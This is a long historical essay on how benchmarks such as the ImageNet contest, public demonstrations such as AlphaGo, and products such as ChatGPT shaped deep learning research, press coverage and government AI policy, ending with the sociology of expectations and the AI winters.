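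Researchers who adopted deep learning gave up some understanding of why their methods worked. At the 2017 NIPS conference, Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht, who had won an award for earlier work on a rival method, compared deep learning to alchemy. LeCun replied that rejecting effective methods because nobody can yet explain them is like looking for lost keys under a street light when you know you dropped them somewhere else.

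This argument is weakest on the role of benchmarks. The field had used them for 25 years before 2012 without any one method taking over, so they cannot explain the change by themselves, as Koch and Peterson accept. Deep learning might also have taken over under any sensible system of evaluation, simply because it worked better. Ruling this out would require comparison with a similar field that had the same data and computers but did not rely on benchmarks, which their history does not include.

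In the paper's original title, benchmarking had "set the stage" for deep learning. A later version, retitled *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, makes the more careful claim that the two reinforced each other. Benchmarks favoured large networks, and because it was hard to see how those networks worked, researchers had to rely even more on benchmarks to judge them. This fits the dates better, since it doesn't require benchmarks to have favoured deep learning all along.

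Benchmarks often favoured deep learning's rivals, because they rewarded whatever worked best with the data and computers available at the time. Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, build on Koch and Peterson's history but point out that support vector machines looked stronger on the benchmarks of the late 1990s, which drew researchers away from neural networks. Researchers had also tried neural networks for translation by 1997, but statistical systems kept winning until the mid-2010s.

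Lotfi and colleagues also give an example that counts somewhat against their own case. The 2014 paper that introduced generative adversarial networks, in which two networks compete and one learns to produce realistic images, did not claim to beat existing methods. One reviewer doubted it was strong enough for NIPS, but the conference accepted it, so a good idea could still be published without a winning score two years after AlexNet.

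### A campaign that began before 2012

Cardon and colleagues agree that data and computing were decisive, but they give more credit to a small group of researchers who spent years trying to change the rules by which others judged them. They describe 1995 to 2007 as an exile. Conferences rejected papers on neural networks, and the group around Hinton, LeCun and Yoshua Bengio depended on a single Canadian funder.

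The usual objection to neural networks was that nobody could guarantee training would not get stuck in a bad solution. If the error during training is pictured as the height of a landscape, a support vector machine's landscape is convex, like a bowl, so going downhill always leads to the lowest point. A neural network's landscape has many hollows, and going downhill may end in a bad one. LeCun thought this concern had become an epidemic, which he called "convexitis". When NIPS rejected the group's papers in 2007, they organised their own meeting at a nearby hotel, where LeCun gave a talk titled "Who Is Afraid of Non-convex Loss Functions?"

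The French researcher also remembers colleagues raising a plainer objection with LeCun, that the networks did not work any better. LeCun replied that there was not enough data. The group found the data partly through companies, which had huge collections of images, speech and text and cared more about correct predictions than about proofs. LeCun's early work on postcodes had used 9,298 handwritten digits, whereas the full ImageNet collection eventually held 14 million pictures.

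Koch and Peterson think accuracy had been the main standard since the 1990s, while Cardon and colleagues describe reviewers who cared more about theory. Both could be right, because neural networks were not clearly more accurate on small datasets. A reviewer could prefer a more elegant method there with little loss of accuracy, but on ImageNet the same preference meant giving up ten percentage points.

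Cardon and colleagues date the start of the wider change to the end of the 2000s, when networks began to displace hand-designed methods in speech, images and translation, one field after another. One of their interviewees, who had worked on speech, handwriting, text and social data, said he had seen the same thing happen every time. Their evidence on this point is thin because they interviewed only three researchers. All three had taken part in the revival of neural networks, and people who win an argument tend to remember their victory as inevitable.

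Their own citation counts put the revival even earlier, in the mid-1990s, when work on neural networks overtook work on rule-based AI. This is consistent with Koch and Peterson's date of 2013, because neural networks had passed rule-based AI long before then but were still only one of several competing statistical methods.

### Caused, or brought forward?

The turn to deep learning would probably have come without the ImageNet contest. Microsoft's speech results, the Swiss team's wins, and the founding of Google Brain and DeepMind all came before October 2012, so the contest cannot have caused any of them. By that autumn, several leading speech groups had also adopted deep networks.

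Other researchers also had access to the ingredients of AlexNet. Andrew Ng's group at Stanford had shown in 2009 that graphics cards could train a neural network up to 70 times faster, and the cards kept improving. The ImageNet photographs were public, and the contest was held every year. If Krizhevsky had never entered, someone else would probably have won with a similar network within a few years. *Academic competitions* (2023), a survey of such contests, takes a similar view, calling ImageNet a catalyst and test bed for deep learning in computer vision but not the source of the technical advances.

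The delay might not have been short, though. The data and the graphics cards existed in 2011, yet nobody entered a deep network that year. AlexNet also depended on someone with a rare talent for programming those cards. Early dates show that the change had begun elsewhere, but not how soon it would have reached computer vision. A delay of one to three years seems a reasonable guess.

The best evidence that the contest itself mattered comes from comparing the Swiss team's 2011 win on traffic signs with the Toronto team's 2012 win on ImageNet. Both teams used the same kind of network on the same kind of hardware, but only the Toronto win transformed computer vision. This comparison is close to a natural experiment on the effect of a famous benchmark, but an imperfect one, because ImageNet was also a much harder test. Sceptics could reasonably doubt that a network good at traffic signs would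 cope with 1,000 categories of ordinary photographs. AlexNet's win showed that this kind of network could, so some of its influence came from new information rather than the contest's fame.

Researchers' own accounts support this. Hinton, LeCun and Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for their work on deep learning, have said that mainstream researchers in computer vision and machine learning had largely abandoned convolutional networks until the 2012 contest. They had a stake in this account, but they also had firsthand experience, because their papers were being rejected. The essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, which is more favourable to benchmarks than Koch and Peterson are, goes further and calls ImageNet "inseparable" from the deep learning revolution.

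The ImageNet result alone does not explain why fields outside computer vision adopted deep learning. Speech recognition changed before it, because of results on its own benchmarks. Translation changed later, once neural systems began to match the older ones on translation tests from 2014 onward. If the prestige of the ImageNet result had been enough to convert a field, translation should have changed sooner. The contest may still have helped indirectly by bringing researchers to new employers. Google's purchase of DNNresearch brought in Ilya Sutskever, who co-wrote one of the main papers on neural translation there in 2014.

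Ahmed and Wahed (2020), in *The De-democratization of AI*, tried to measure the effect on company research. They collected 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences between 2000 and 2019. Ten of the conferences were on AI, and the other 47 covered subjects that deep learning had affected much less. The difficulty is to estimate how many papers companies would have published at the AI conferences if deep learning had not taken off. Their model is:

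Y_it = δ_it θ_it + x_it β + λ_i f_t + α_i + η_t + ε_it

Here Y_it is the number of papers with a company author at conference i in year t, and x_it is the conference's total number of papers. f_t represents trends that run through all of computer science, and λ_i is how closely each conference follows them. α_i accounts for lasting differences between conferences, η_t accounts for good and bad years, and ε_it is random error. δ_it is 1 for AI conferences from 2012 onward and 0 otherwise, so θ_it is the effect to be estimated. The method estimates the common trends from the 47 other conferences, uses each AI conference's record before 2012 to estimate how it follows them, and projects that pattern forward. The effect is the difference between the projection and the actual number of papers with a company author.

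The 46 large technology companies published an average of about 44 more papers per AI conference per year than projected. For comparison, these companies averaged 23 papers a year across all the conferences in the study. Large companies outside technology showed no increase. Most of the extra papers were joint work with universities, and when Ahmed and Wahed divided the credit for each paper among its authors, the increase fell by half, to 22. The top 50 universities also published about 40 more papers than projected, while those ranked 201 to 300 published about 14 fewer.

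Two checks support the result. Ahmed and Wahed found no effect when they applied the method to software engineering conferences, or when they treated 2009 as the year of the change. The second check suggests that the companies' early interest in deep learning had not yet produced an unusual number of papers by 2012.

Ahmed and Wahed call this the effect of the "ImageNet shock", but their method cannot separate the contest from other changes after 2012 that affected AI and not the rest of computer science, including the speech results and the spread of graphics cards. They also treat deep learning's success on these cards as a surprise, and quote a 2009 paper that described deep models as "too slow for large-scale applications". That paper, from Ng's group, showed how graphics cards could solve the problem.

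The effect also stayed small until 2014, became much larger from 2016, and reached about 180 papers per conference in 2019. Some delay is natural because companies need time to hire people and build laboratories, but Ahmed and Wahed note that the increase followed the growth in computing power. Training on graphics cards was fairly uncommon before 2014, researchers began using 10 to 100 of them at once between 2014 and 2016, and specialised chips allowed larger experiments after that. The contest can explain why Baidu made an offer in the autumn of 2012, but most of the growth in company research came years later, when far more computing power was available.

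## What drew the attention of the press, the public and governments

Deep learning reached the front page of the *New York Times* on 24 November 2012, the month after Krizhevsky presented AlexNet in Florence. In *Scientists See Promise in Deep-Learning Programs*, Markoff (2012) wrote that technology companies were reporting startling gains in computer vision, speech recognition and the search for new drugs. He quoted Hinton and LeCun but did not mention the ImageNet contest.

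### The evidence on the front page

Markoff led with the Merck contest. Anthony Goldbloom, the head of Kaggle, which ran it, called the result breathtaking and told him "it is the first time that deep learning won". Goldbloom was wrong unless he meant Kaggle's own contests, since Markoff also reported the Swiss team's win on traffic signs a year earlier. Markoff was impressed that the students had designed their software without knowing how the molecules bind to their targets, but Merck had disguised the data, so all the contestants had little choice but to work without that knowledge.

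Markoff then described Google's experiment with unlabelled pictures, misreporting its 16,000 processor cores as 16,000 computers, and a live demonstration in the Chinese city of Tianjin. Richard Rashid, the head of research at Microsoft, lectured there in English while a program displayed his words on a large screen. He then began pausing after each sentence while the computer translated it into Mandarin and spoke it in a simulation of his voice, and the audience applauded. Rashid acknowledged that the software still got one word in seven or eight wrong, compared with one in four or five before. Markoff also listed two products that already used deep learning, Apple's voice assistant Siri and Google's Street View, which used it to read addresses.

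Within a week, Steed (2012) summarised the story in *Recent Developments in Deep Learning*, a post on a blog for the computing research community. She picked out Siri, Street View and the traffic signs, and didn't mention the ImageNet contest either.

Markoff's story did not name ImageNet, although Google's researchers had tested their program on pictures from that collection. LeCun, who had called AlexNet's result a turning point the month before, told Markoff that such jumps in accuracy were "very rare indeed", and he may well have had the ImageNet contest in mind. Markoff may have left the contest out simply because a top-5 error rate takes a paragraph to explain, while a new drug is easier for readers to understand.

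One article cannot show what the whole press thought, but this one is evidence against the view that the ImageNet win first drew the public's attention to deep learning. In November 2012, the case for deep learning was that one method had produced good results in several largely unrelated fields. ImageNet probably came to be seen as the founding event later, because computer vision changed so completely afterwards and people tend to trace a beginning to the event with the clearest consequences.

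Markoff's story was therefore about success carrying over from one domain to another, based on a handful of results. He was careful to remind readers that researchers in the 1960s had thought a working artificial intelligence was ten years away, and that a wave of AI companies had collapsed in the 1980s.

### A slow start in the newspapers

In 2013 *MIT Technology Review* put deep learning on its annual list of ten breakthrough technologies. Such lists mostly reach people who already follow technology, and general newspapers were slower to take notice. Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, counted the articles from 2010 to 2024 in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal* that a news database tagged with AI as a main subject. There were very few until 2015. The number rose steadily from about 2016, peaked in 2019, fell, and then rose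 sharply in 2023. The count depends on the database's labels, so it could miss early articles about deep learning that the database filed under other subjects.

Other studies give roughly the same dates. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, reviewed earlier research and placed the start of the rise between 2014 and 2016. In one study they cite, covering 1991 to 2018, about 40% of all mentions of AI came from the final year.

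By 2014 computer vision had already turned to deep networks, and the hiring rush had begun. Most coverage in general newspapers came later, so it is hard to argue that press excitement over the contests drove the early research or hiring.

### AlphaGo in Seoul

The next event to reach a mass audience was a match in the board game Go, held in Seoul in March 2016. AlphaGo, a program from Google-owned DeepMind, won four of five games against Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. It used deep networks to suggest promising moves and judge positions, and combined them with a search that looked several moves ahead. In 2014, people had expected such a win to take another decade, according to Quartz's *China got a wake up call on AI*.

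The match was a much weaker measurement than the ImageNet contest because it was only five games against one person, with no rival programs and no way for outsiders to repeat it. But it worked far better as a public event, since a viewer only had to know who had won.

The yearly newspaper counts start rising in 2016, but they can't separate AlphaGo's effect from that of everything else that happened in AI that year. The evidence from South Korea is more direct, though it consists of reports rather than counts. South China Morning Post's *Now it's personal* reports headlines about the "horrifying evolution" of artificial intelligence and a Go correspondent's remark that many people drank that night. Sung and Hwang (2017), in *A Review of Intelligent Society Studies*, credit the AlphaGo match with making terms such as "artificial intelligence" and "fourth industrial revolution" familiar to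 ordinary Koreans.

On 14 March, the day before the last game of the match, South Korea's industry ministry met with experts and promised to raise yearly research funding in areas such as robots, drones and self-driving cars from 13 billion won to 20 billion, or about $17 million, as ETNews reported in *Need for Public and Private Corporation Is Urgent*. On 17 March the government published its strategy for the "intelligent information industry". It promised a research institute that private companies would set up and 1 trillion won by 2020, which GovInsider reported in dollars in *South Korea to spend $840 million on AI research*. In August the government chose AI as one of its national strategic projects, with a budget of 768 billion won, and a long-term master plan followed on 27 December.

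Two days after a Go match was too soon to have written a five-year strategy from scratch. ETNews reported that the science ministry had decided to speed up its work, so some work already existed. In 2013 the ministry had announced that a computer would be the country's quiz champion by 2017. Outside government, *Trend Analysis and National Policy for Artificial Intelligence* (Kim, 2016) proposed a national AI policy, and its journal received the paper on 15 February, more than three weeks before the first game.

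The best check on the sums is *지능정보 분야 투자우선순위 설정에 관한 연구*, Lee Dong-wook's study of where the new money should go. Lee, who worked for the state institute that evaluates and plans research, added up the government's existing AI spending for 2016, 135.2 billion won, and projected it forward to 2020, for a five-year total of 744.1 billion won. So only about 260 billion of the trillion won, roughly a quarter, was new.

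His figures also show that more than a third of the 2016 budget went to brain science and brain engineering, while machine learning, the field AlphaGo came from, got 2.9 billion won, about 2%. The experts he surveyed ranked machine learning as the most important of the core AI technologies, and he recommended putting much of the new money there. So "already under way" describes the budget accurately but rather overstates South Korea's interest in deep learning. Park Dae-keun, an economist at Hanyang University, similarly told the NZ Herald that investing in AI became a government catchphrase after the match and that officials had paid it little attention before.

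Lee Dong-wook describes fierce competition for the new funds among ministries and companies, some of which relabelled existing projects as AI. The private research institute was due to open in the first half of 2016 but opened in October.

Governments in countries that had not seen a national champion lose were also making AI policy in 2016. According to a list from SPRi, South Korea's software policy institute, the United States, where few people play Go, published a national AI research strategy in October and a report on AI and the economy in December. Japan had set up a council on AI strategy in April. South Korea would probably have had some strategy of its own within a year or so even without the match. The match seems to have brought it forward by some months, added about a third to the spending already projected, and given machine learning a much stronger claim to the money.

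The match also remains a symbol. In April 2026, the science ministry signed an agreement with Google DeepMind and emphasized the match's tenth anniversary, according to Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Science and ICT and Google DeepMind Partner on 'K-Moonshot'*. Digital Today reported that the ministry launched a forum on AI and society the same month and also linked it to the anniversary.

### China's "Sputnik moment"

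In July 2017 China's cabinet, the State Council, published a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Many accounts trace this plan to AlphaGo, which had beaten Lee and then, in May 2017, China's Ke Jie, the world's best player. *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (Ding, 2018) reports that two professors who advised on the plan called AlphaGo's success a "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked the United States in 1957. Axios' *Sunday's technology stories* (2017) used the same phrase.

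Ding, Axios and Quartz all took this claim from the *New York Times*, which, as Quartz notes, did not name the professors. The claim therefore rests on the word of two people, although they were in a good position to know. They were describing what had moved officials. The wider public may have played a smaller part, since Axios reports that the authorities blocked live coverage of Ke's defeat.

Chinese officials had begun planning for AI before AlphaGo played Lee. In March 2015 they started drafting a policy called "Internet Plus", which the State Council issued that July. USITO's *NDRC and MIIT Provide Detail for 'Internet Plus' Action Plan* lists its 11 areas of action, with artificial intelligence last, after convenient transportation and green ecology. In May 2016 the central planning agency and other departments issued a three-year plan for AI. The plan's opening lines, in CSET's *Internet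 Artificial Intelligence Three Year Action and Implementation Plan*, present it as a way to carry out the 2015 policy. Ding calls it a myth that China's AI planning began in July 2017.

AI became a higher priority for the Chinese government after March 2016, but the timing does not fit neatly with the Sputnik story. According to Ding, the professors said that AlphaGo made officials immediately reconsider their AI strategy. Yet in July 2016, four months after Lee's defeat, the government announced 15 large national science projects that did not include AI. It added AI in February 2017, before Ke had played. Lists of this kind take a long time to draft, so the first omission may mean little. Between the two announcements, in the autumn of 2016, the White House published its AI reports, and Ding finds evidence that Chinese planners used American strategy as a reference point for their own.

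When China's 2017 AI plan appeared, Creemers, Triolo and colleagues (2017) explained it in *China’s Plan to ‘Lead’ in AI* without mentioning AlphaGo's Go matches. They saw in it the habits of central planning and a science ministry that was losing influence and wanted to stay relevant. The plan's target of 1 trillion yuan (about $150 billion) by 2030 is for the core AI industry's yearly output, not promised government spending.

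Chinese companies had moved into AI before the state did. New America's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (2018) argues that the government was "riding a wave" of private development, and that when it named a "national team" of four AI companies in late 2017, it assigned them work they were already doing. Baidu was one of the four. Kai Yu, who had been behind Baidu's bid for Hinton's team in 2012, had since founded his own company, and he sat on the committee that advised the government on the plan. If the ImageNet contest influenced Chinese policy at all, it probably did so through people like him.

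AlphaGo's effect is harder to determine in China than in South Korea, which has a strategy with a known date and a budget to compare it with. AlphaGo probably helped persuade Chinese officials to give AI a higher place in plans they would have written anyway.

### ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a free public chatbot, on 30 November 2022. To measure the press's response, Ryazanov and colleagues searched 18 of the most visited English-language news sites without a paywall (eight American, five British and five Indian) for articles about AI from the six months before the launch and the six months after. After removing duplicates and articles that didn't discuss AI, they had 5,846.

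In their summary, they report that media attention rose tenfold from an already historically high level. But the paper's monthly averages are 132 articles before the launch and 842 after it, an increase of a little over six times. They collected the articles through Google, which may favour recent pages and so exaggerate the growth. Even so, only an enormous search bias could produce a sixfold rise by itself.

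AI coverage about tripled on BuzzFeed and grew roughly tenfold on the Indian sites. Fox News had hardly covered AI before, and only about 1% of its articles in the sample date from the first six months. On most of the sites, between a quarter and half of the later articles didn't mention ChatGPT, so much of the new coverage was about AI in general. Google searches for AI also jumped after the launch.

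ChatGPT's launch was only part of what drew news coverage. Columbia Journalism Review's *How the media is covering ChatGPT* reports that, in separate counts of online and television news, coverage rose sharply in January and February 2023. By then the chatbot had been public for two months, and it had passed a million users in its first few days. The new developments were corporate. Microsoft had put a related chatbot into its search engine, Google had announced a competitor, and BuzzFeed had said it would use ChatGPT to produce content. Business channels, led by CNBC, covered the subject more than general news channels did. After six months ChatGPT was getting about as much coverage as cryptocurrencies had in 2021, when the price of Bitcoin peaked.

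Many people also remained unfamiliar with the technology despite the coverage. In an April 2023 Fox News poll, about half of American voters said they were not very or not at all familiar with programs like ChatGPT.

OpenAI had sold developers access to earlier language models of the same family since 2020, which allows a rough comparison. Newspaper counts by Vicsek and colleagues show that AI coverage was below its 2019 peak in 2021 and early 2022, when those models were already in use. ChatGPT was easier to talk to and better at following instructions, but these improvements were small compared with the change in who could try it. Wider access therefore seems the likelier reason for the sixfold rise in coverage.

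### Does the press just repeat what companies tell it?

Many researchers think news coverage of AI is largely uncritical and helps build up the hype. Nielsen collects the evidence in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*. His institute at Oxford studied British coverage in 2018 and found that nearly 60% of the articles were tied to a company's product, initiative or announcement. A third of the people and organisations quoted came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. Researchers in Canada similarly found that the news treated AI mainly as a business story and included few critics. A review of 30 studies found that coverage was growing quickly, largely positive, and mostly about the economy. *Freezing out* (Dandurand, McKelvey and Roberge, 2023) also starts from the observation that mainstream coverage often emphasises AI's benefits over its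 downsides.

Vicsek and colleagues examined all 208 articles in three leading American newspapers from July 2021 to June 2022 in which AI was the central topic. Three trained graduate students coded each article for 40 features. Most of the articles contained neither hype nor its opposite. When reporters used strong language, they more often described AI as falling short of earlier promises than as a revolution. More than half of the articles mentioned AI's shortcomings, and only five mentioned mass unemployment. Hype usually took up a sentence or two and came from someone developing the product.

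However, the study covers a quiet year, when coverage had been falling since 2019 and ChatGPT had not yet appeared. The British study dates from 2018, when coverage was still rising, so both findings could be correct for their own periods. Among the three newspapers, benefits outweighed costs in 58% of the *Wall Street Journal*'s articles, compared with 29% of the *Washington Post*'s.

Vicsek and colleagues reach a conclusion similar to Nielsen's about the influence of sources. Of the articles that quoted only people with a stake in the AI product under discussion, 71% stressed its benefits, compared with 12% of those that quoted nobody with a stake. Part of this gap must come from the choice of subject, because a reporter covering a product launch will naturally call the company, while a reporter investigating a scandal will call someone else. But the gap does suggest that an article's tone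 depends a good deal on whom it quotes. University researchers describing their own systems were about as enthusiastic as companies.

A third view is that "hype" is the wrong word. João Magalhães and Rik Smit studied coverage from 2020 to 2023 in one newspaper each from the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil. According to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, they found that journalists portrayed AI as inevitable but said it might turn out well or badly. Magalhães does not think this excuses the journalists, because treating the technology as inevitable also serves the companies that sell it.

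Press coverage presented AI as a danger more often after ChatGPT's launch. Ryazanov and colleagues used software to pick out sentences about danger, risk or crime, and two readers then reviewed 200 from before the launch and 200 from after it. AI was the source of the danger in about a third of the earlier sentences and about two thirds of the later ones. Mentions of fraud and cheating, along with warnings that didn't specify the threat, accounted for much of the change. The press was therefore not just repeating corporate optimism, though frightening articles can make a technology look as powerful as admiring ones do.

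### Contests, demonstrations and products

A benchmark win persuades people who understand the benchmark, which explains why AlexNet could transform computer vision within a year while the number of newspaper articles hardly changed. The Merck contest helped put deep learning on a front page, but the article mentioned the contest only as one item in a list.

A staged demonstration needs less explanation than a benchmark result, and its organiser chooses the date, the place and the opponent. It works best on people who already care about the task, which is why a Go match had more effect in Seoul than a better controlled test would have. The attention can also turn into criticism. IBM's Watson became famous when it beat two human champions on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Ten years later, in one of the articles that Vicsek and colleagues analysed, the *New York Times* described Watson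 as a sobering example of hype because IBM had achieved so little of its grand plans for it.

Usable products have drawn by far the most attention, though not every such product did. Siri and Street View had millions of users in 2012, but probably few of them knew that a neural network was involved. With ChatGPT, people could see that they were using AI, and any journalist with a web browser could try it. Jenna Burrell, of the research institute Data & Society, told Columbia Journalism Review that one reason for the flood of coverage may be the tool's direct implications for journalism. The British figures from 2018 also suggest that products draw coverage, since most AI news by then already started with a company announcement. That category is broad, though, and would include an event such as the AlphaGo match.

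The early contest wins seem to have contributed little directly to public attention. Markoff didn't use the 2012 ImageNet contest in his front-page story, so he could have written nearly the same story without it. The large increases in attention came in 2016 and after 2022, and people could be impressed by AlphaGo or ChatGPT without having heard of ImageNet.

The indirect contribution is larger and harder to measure. Google bought DeepMind during the rush for talent that the contest had helped to start, and Google's money and computers supported AlphaGo. Ilya Sutskever, of the AlexNet team, co-founded OpenAI in 2015. Neither link was indispensable, since DeepMind had investors before 2012 and other laboratories were building language models. If computer vision would otherwise have adopted deep learning one to three years later, AlphaGo and ChatGPT would probably have been somewhat delayed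 too. The public would still have learned about deep learning from a game and a chatbot, perhaps a year or two later.

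## How expectations feed on themselves, and how they break

By 2017 companies and governments had committed large sums to deep learning, mostly because of what they expected it to do later. Sociologists have studied such commitments since the 1990s, in fields such as stem cells and nanotechnology, and call their approach the sociology of expectations. The central claim of the editorial *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006) is that forecasts about a technology help shape what becomes of it. *A Sociology of Expectations* (Brown and Michael, 2003) adds that forecasts matter most before a product exists, when its developers can't yet show investors any practical value.

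### How a promise becomes an obligation

The sociologist Harro van Lente worked out much of the mechanism, which *Expectations in Nanotechnology and in Energy* (Borup and Konrad, 2004) summarises as a cycle of promises and requirements. A researcher describes a vague but attractive possibility. If funders accept it, they turn it into a list of specific things the technology must do, and set aside money and time for the work before it has to support itself financially. The results support a more specific promise, and the cycle repeats. The gap between promise and reality won't necessarily shrink each time.

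Backing out gets harder as more people act on the promise. A company that has hired fifty specialists needs work for them, and its competitors worry about being left behind. *The past futures of techno-scientific promises* (Joly and Le Renard, 2021) argues that promises make a new technology seem necessary and align many people's plans. The bidding for Hinton's company had this effect on Baidu's managers in 2012.

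Moore's law, the forecast that the number of transistors on a chip will double about every two years, shows how an expectation can help to bring about its own fulfilment. A robotics researcher in Britain recalled colleagues arguing that anyone with a very long calculation should wait for faster computers. Suppose the calculation would take T years on today's machines, and that speed doubles every two years. Someone who waits w years before starting will finish after

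w + T / 2^(w/2) years.

For a calculation that would take ten years on current computers, the best plan is to wait about 3.6 years, buy new computers, and finish 6.5 years from the start. Waiting helps whenever the calculation would take more than about 2.9 years on current computers, which is close to the researcher's own rule of two or three. The trend held partly because chipmakers planned for it, though he compared it to a natural law. Each chipmaker assumed its rivals would keep to the schedule and invested enough to keep up.

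Deep learning's backers likewise paid for larger networks after 2012 because they expected better results, and they got them. But an expectation can fulfill itself this way only if money can buy what is missing. Google could buy graphics cards and pay people to label photographs. More money may only lead to more promises when the obstacle is a problem nobody knows how to solve.

### Why researchers overpromise

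The robotics researcher was one of 25 British-based AI specialists whom Galanos (2023) interviewed between 2017 and 2019 for *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence*. Many disliked hype but admitted contributing to it. One described a psychologist who wanted to study autistic children in schools with a small desktop robot. His technical colleagues warned him not to promise that the robot would understand the children, because speech recognition didn't yet work on children's voices. The social scientists who reviewed his proposal in an internal selection round refused to put it forward unless he made that promise. They may have assumed that software that understood adults would also understand children.

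The AI label mattered as well as the promise. An engineer who applied machine learning to construction said that reviewers would reject a proposal for "traditional machine learning" because it wasn't AI. Another specialist had tried to sell wealthy investors an automated investment fund in 2007 and 2008, with little success. He said, with some exaggeration, that a decade later anyone with AI in a business plan could get money.

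A veteran of Britain's AI programme of the 1980s defended the bold forecasts of the field's founders as "motivational statements", meant to make people want to join in. He thought careful qualifications would have spoiled the effect. The trouble came when politicians took the statements for predictions. This defence is too generous, because funders usually can't tell a motivational statement from a prediction, and the speaker benefits from the confusion.

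The interviews show how researchers explain their behaviour, but they don't measure how often researchers overpromise. They do suggest a less obvious harm, which is that favouring one method can weaken others. One interviewee, who worked on evolutionary methods, watched his department shift towards statistical machine learning around 2000, when it merged with others, and felt that approaches like his fell out of favour. If the favoured method gets most of the money and students, its later lead over its rivals is partly a result of that support.

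### Reading the future from a benchmark

Benchmarks attach numbers to promises of this kind. Campolo (2025) argues in *State-of-the-Art* that a series of rising scores encourages people to assume the pattern will continue. When scores approach the maximum, researchers move to a harder benchmark, as they did from GLUE, a set of nine language tasks, to SuperGLUE. This gives scores room to rise again, so the rise never seems to end.

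Campolo offers this as a hypothesis and has no data on what people conclude from such curves. Extrapolating from them is often sensible. Anyone who expected the ImageNet error to keep falling after 2013 would have been right until the contest ended. But one of the researchers Galanos interviewed described how a team seems to solve all the big difficulties quickly and then gets stuck. The early part of the curve looks much the same in both cases.

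Scaling laws, which estimate a model's performance from its size, its data and the computing used to train it, take extrapolation further. They forecast what a larger model would achieve, so an investor who believes the forecast can help it come true by paying to build the model. But the forecast applies only to the measure researchers fitted it to. They can't tell from a curve of image-recognition errors how a network will do on medical records. Campolo considers benchmark expectations rather conservative, since they lead people to expect more of the same. Striking demonstrations have misled people much more than benchmarks have.

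### The perceptron, Watson and driverless cars

In July 1958 Frank Rosenblatt and the US Navy showed reporters a perceptron simulated on an IBM computer. After about 50 attempts it had learned to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right. The *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected the eventual machine to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its own existence.

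A perceptron with one layer of adjustable weights cannot learn some very simple rules. With two inputs x₁ and x₂, each either 0 or 1, it answers "yes" when

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > t,

where w₁ and w₂ are its weights and t is a threshold. Suppose it should answer "yes" when exactly one input is on. It must answer "no" when both are off, so t cannot be negative. It must answer "yes" to each input alone, so w₁ and w₂ must both be greater than t. But then their sum is also greater than t, and it wrongly answers "yes" when both are on.

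Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved more general limits of this kind in 1969, in the critique that helped stop most research on neural networks. One specialist Galanos interviewed stressed that their proofs covered only a particular class of networks. A network with a hidden layer can learn the rule above, although researchers at the time had no widely known way to train one. People generalized too far from this limited failure, as they had from the small success before it.

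IBM's Watson won *Jeopardy!* in February 2011, and within days the company announced plans to use it in medicine. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston began working with IBM on a system to advise on cancer treatment. A University of Texas audit later found that the project had cost $62 million, and the hospital shelved the system without using it to treat patients. In January 2022, IBM agreed to sell much of its health data business.

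A quiz clue has one short answer, which usually appears somewhere in published text. A doctor has to interpret an incomplete record full of abbreviations, and experts may disagree about the right treatment. An AI researcher told Galanos that none of Watson's techniques was revolutionary, and that IBM's achievement was combining them with money and collaborators no university could match. IBM could spend as heavily on medicine, but money couldn't supply agreed answers where experts disagreed.

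Driverless cars also became famous through contests. In 2004, the best vehicle in DARPA's desert race covered less than eight miles of a roughly 140-mile course. A year later, Stanford University's car finished a 132-mile course in just under seven hours, and four others also finished. In 2007, six cars completed a course in a mock town, where they had to obey traffic rules among other vehicles but met no pedestrians. Google hired several of the contestants and started its own project in 2009. In 2012, at the signing of California's driverless-car law, Google co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to use such cars within five years.

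By November 2019, a Gartner analyst judged that expectations for driverless cars had peaked and were still falling, according to Curry (2019), in *Gartner*. A researcher who corresponded with Galanos thought the delay in driverless cars was already deflating claims about AI in general. Several companies gave up, but Google's parent company kept funding its project, now called Waymo, which opened a fully driverless service to the public in the Phoenix area in 2020.

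By November 2026 Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week, as *Fortune* reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). The company's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles found that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. But California barred the cars from freeways that month after several entered a construction closure, and Waymo then paused freeway rides nationwide. *Carscoops* reported two safety recalls by the end of the month, one of which did not yet have a fix.

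Brin was wrong about the date but right that driverless cars would work, at least in some cities. Anyone who concluded in 2019 that they had failed would also have been wrong. The promise survived the delay because a rich owner kept funding the work. Smaller firms with the same technical prospects might have had to stop.

### What happened in the AI winters

An AI winter happens only when many funders lose confidence at about the same time. HIIG's *AI in the hype cycle* (2019), a short history from a Berlin research institute, dates the first winter from the early 1970s to 1980. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, had predicted in 1965 that machines would be able to do any human job within 20 years. In 1966, researchers at MIT planned to build a significant part of a computer vision system over one summer. In 1973, the mathematician James Lighthill reported to Britain's research council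 that the field had missed most of its goals, and funding fell sharply.

This was a promise cycle breaking down. The researcher who defended the perceptron told Galanos that scientists had made their forecasts honestly, but expectations grew faster than they discovered how hard the problems were. They therefore failed to meet the promises in their grant applications. Rival groups made matters worse by competing for money instead of defending the field together. This explanation fits Britain better than the United States, where Congress had also restricted military funding for research without a direct military use. That rule applied to all of science, so some of the American decline had little to do with disappointment in AI.

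Expert systems, which apply rules dictated by specialists, brought funding back to AI in the early 1980s. They failed in situations their rules didn't cover, and writing the rules took too much work for the modest results. Both the US and Japan cut their programmes. Borup and Konrad describe this wider pattern as a hype-disappointment cycle, in which expectations suddenly lose their power to coordinate people and may later grow again, sometimes in a changed form.

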